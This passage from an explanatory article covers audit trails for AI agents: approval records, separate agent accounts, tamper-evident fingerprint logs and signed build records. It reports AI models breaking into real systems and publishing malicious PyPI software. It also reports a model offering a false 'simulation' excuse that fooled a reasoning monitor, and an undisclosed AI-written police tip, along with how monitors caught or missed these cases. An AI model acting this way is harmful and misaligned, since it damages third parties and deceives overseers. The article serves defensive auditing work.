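| What the approver was shown | "Delete volume 7f3a?" | Whether the approver could tell it was a production volume |
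| The decision | Lee approved after three seconds | Who decided, and roughly how carefully |
| The result | Volume deleted, production database offline | What needs repair |

Many systems store only the command and the word "approved", and leave out what the approver saw. In this example, Lee saw a string of characters and could not tell that the volume held production data, so the problem lies more with the prompt than with Lee. A record of what the approver saw would also show whether the Amazon engineer approved Kiro's change or never saw a prompt.

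Audit trails should also include the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't prove why the agent acted. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It withdrew that conclusion in September. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had published malicious software in PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

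Anthropic could run this experiment because the transcript preserved what the model had seen at each step. A summary would not have been enough, though summaries are still useful for everyday checking. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a triage system trained to give three to five short reasons for each verdict instead of a chain of 10 to 15 steps. An analyst can read these quickly, but the steps left out may include the one that went wrong, so a SOC should keep the full log as well.

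A detailed log can leak secrets. If a command contains a password, the log will contain it too, and anyone who can read the log can use the password. The logging program should replace each secret with a label before it stores the entry.

### When an agent works under a person's account

If an agent deletes a volume using Priya's account, the log will show that Priya deleted it. The entry looks the same whether she typed the command, approved the agent's request or knew nothing about it, so an investigator has to rely on her memory or on other records. A stolen key also becomes harder to spot, because a thief's commands would appear under her name too.

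At the startup Bashi AI, nobody could tell afterwards which approvals from Manji's account were Manji's own decisions. With a bot account, the record may instead name the agent but not the developer who asked for the work.

A better arrangement gives each agent its own account and records both the agent and the person it is working for in every entry. The login system should add both names, because an agent that enters them itself could get them wrong. Separate accounts also let a team withdraw an agent's access without locking out its user.

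Other organisations' records have the same gap. The model wrote the Philadelphia tip in the first person and left the optional name and contact fields blank. Nothing in the text showed the police that an AI had written it.

### How a tamper-evident log works

An intruder, or an employee who made a mistake, may want to change the record afterwards. AIDA's agents could add to their shared ledger but not overwrite it, though that rule doesn't stop an administrator from editing the stored file. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a number that a program calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

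In a simplified version, the program turns each entry into a number, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the program starts from 0. If the first fingerprint is 214 and the second entry's number is 350, then 214 × 7 + 350 = 1,848, and the second fingerprint is 848.

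Later, someone changes the second entry from "rejects" to "approves", which changes its number from 350 to 391.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent asks to delete volume 12 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2. Lee rejects the request | 350, then 391 | 848 | 889 |
| 3. Agent deletes volume 12 | 527 | 463 | 750 |
| 4. Service confirms the deletion | 468 | 709 | 718 |

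If the forger changes only the text, the second entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 848. If the forger then replaces 848 with 889, the third entry no longer matches, because its stored fingerprint should now be 750 instead of 463. The forger therefore has to replace every later fingerprint, including the last. Anyone who noted down the original last fingerprint, 709, can see that the log has changed.

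In this toy version, a forger could easily invent a different entry with the same fingerprint. Real logs use much longer fingerprints from functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to make that impractical.

Matching fingerprints do not show that an entry is true. If a faulty program had originally written "Lee approves the request", every fingerprint would still match. The log also cannot reveal an action that was never recorded in it, such as a command that an agent sent with a key it found elsewhere. To find missing actions, a team has to compare the log with another record, such as the hosting company's list of deletions. The police similarly confirmed Anthropic's account by checking their own website's records.

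If nobody has saved the fingerprint 709 elsewhere, a forger can recalculate all the fingerprints and produce a log that looks consistent. The forger could also delete the fourth entry unnoticed, because the first three would still match. A team should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change. If it sends one every hour, a forger could still rewrite entries added since the last copy.

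### Signed build records

Fingerprints can also help trace released software back to the code that people reviewed. When a build service finishes a package, it calculates the package's fingerprint. It then writes a record containing that fingerprint, the repository's name and the exact commit it built, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record came from that service and has not changed.

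Before installing the package, a user's software recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the package is the one the service built from that commit. Someone must then check that the commit went through review, for example by looking up its pull request and approvals.

Each check catches a different kind of attack. The malicious Nx packages had no signed build record, so a rule that refused packages without one would have blocked them. The altered Amazon Q extension would have passed that rule, because the attacker changed the code in the repository before Amazon's normal release process built it. The build record would have been genuine but would have pointed to a version containing the attacker's change.

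A signed record also can't show how good the review was. If an agent approved the change through a person's account, the signature would still be valid.

### What official guidance asks organisations to log

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its catalogue of security controls that audit records establish what happened, when and where it happened, its cause and outcome, and which people or programs were involved. For the most sensitive systems, the catalogue also calls for storing audit records on a physically separate system and protecting them with cryptography. NIST's incident-response guidance, revised in 2025, recommends that investigators also record their own actions and preserve the integrity and origin of the evidence they collect.

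These lists were not written specifically for AI agents. An organisation could satisfy the basic list without storing what an agent had read or what an approver saw. The guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners goes further and recommends comparing an agent's reports with system logs. This comparison would reveal an agent that reported success after a failed command, but a team would still need to store the approval prompt to investigate a bad approval.

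### How much later review catches

The published dates give some idea of how long serious mistakes can sit in a log.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found or disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 19 visa applications | August 2025 | Disclosed to the State Department in October 2026 | About 14 months |
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Found in August | About 7 months |
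| Earliest of the three other break-ins | April 2026 | Found in July | About 3 months |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | Found on 28 September | 72 days |

All of these incidents went undetected until a special review. Routine checking might have found them sooner. The table leaves out undiscovered incidents, so the typical delay could be longer than it shows.

The dates don't establish a catch rate either. Anthropic's first search found three of the four break-ins now known, so its catch rate was at most 75%. The larger search found all four, but Anthropic already knew about them, and four cases are too few to show how reliably it would find others.

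Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main break-ins. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run caught two. They missed the PyPI attack because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. Auto mode's classifier would also have blocked two of the three. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the blocking tools Anthropic built into its web access stopped every case in the October report. These tests used known incidents, and future ones may differ.

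A company could add staged transcripts to the ones it searches, just as a SOC can plant staged alerts in its queue, then measure what share the reviewers found and how many days they took. Some transcripts should contain a break-in and others a smaller mistake, such as an unwanted form submission. In some, the model should give a convincing but false excuse.
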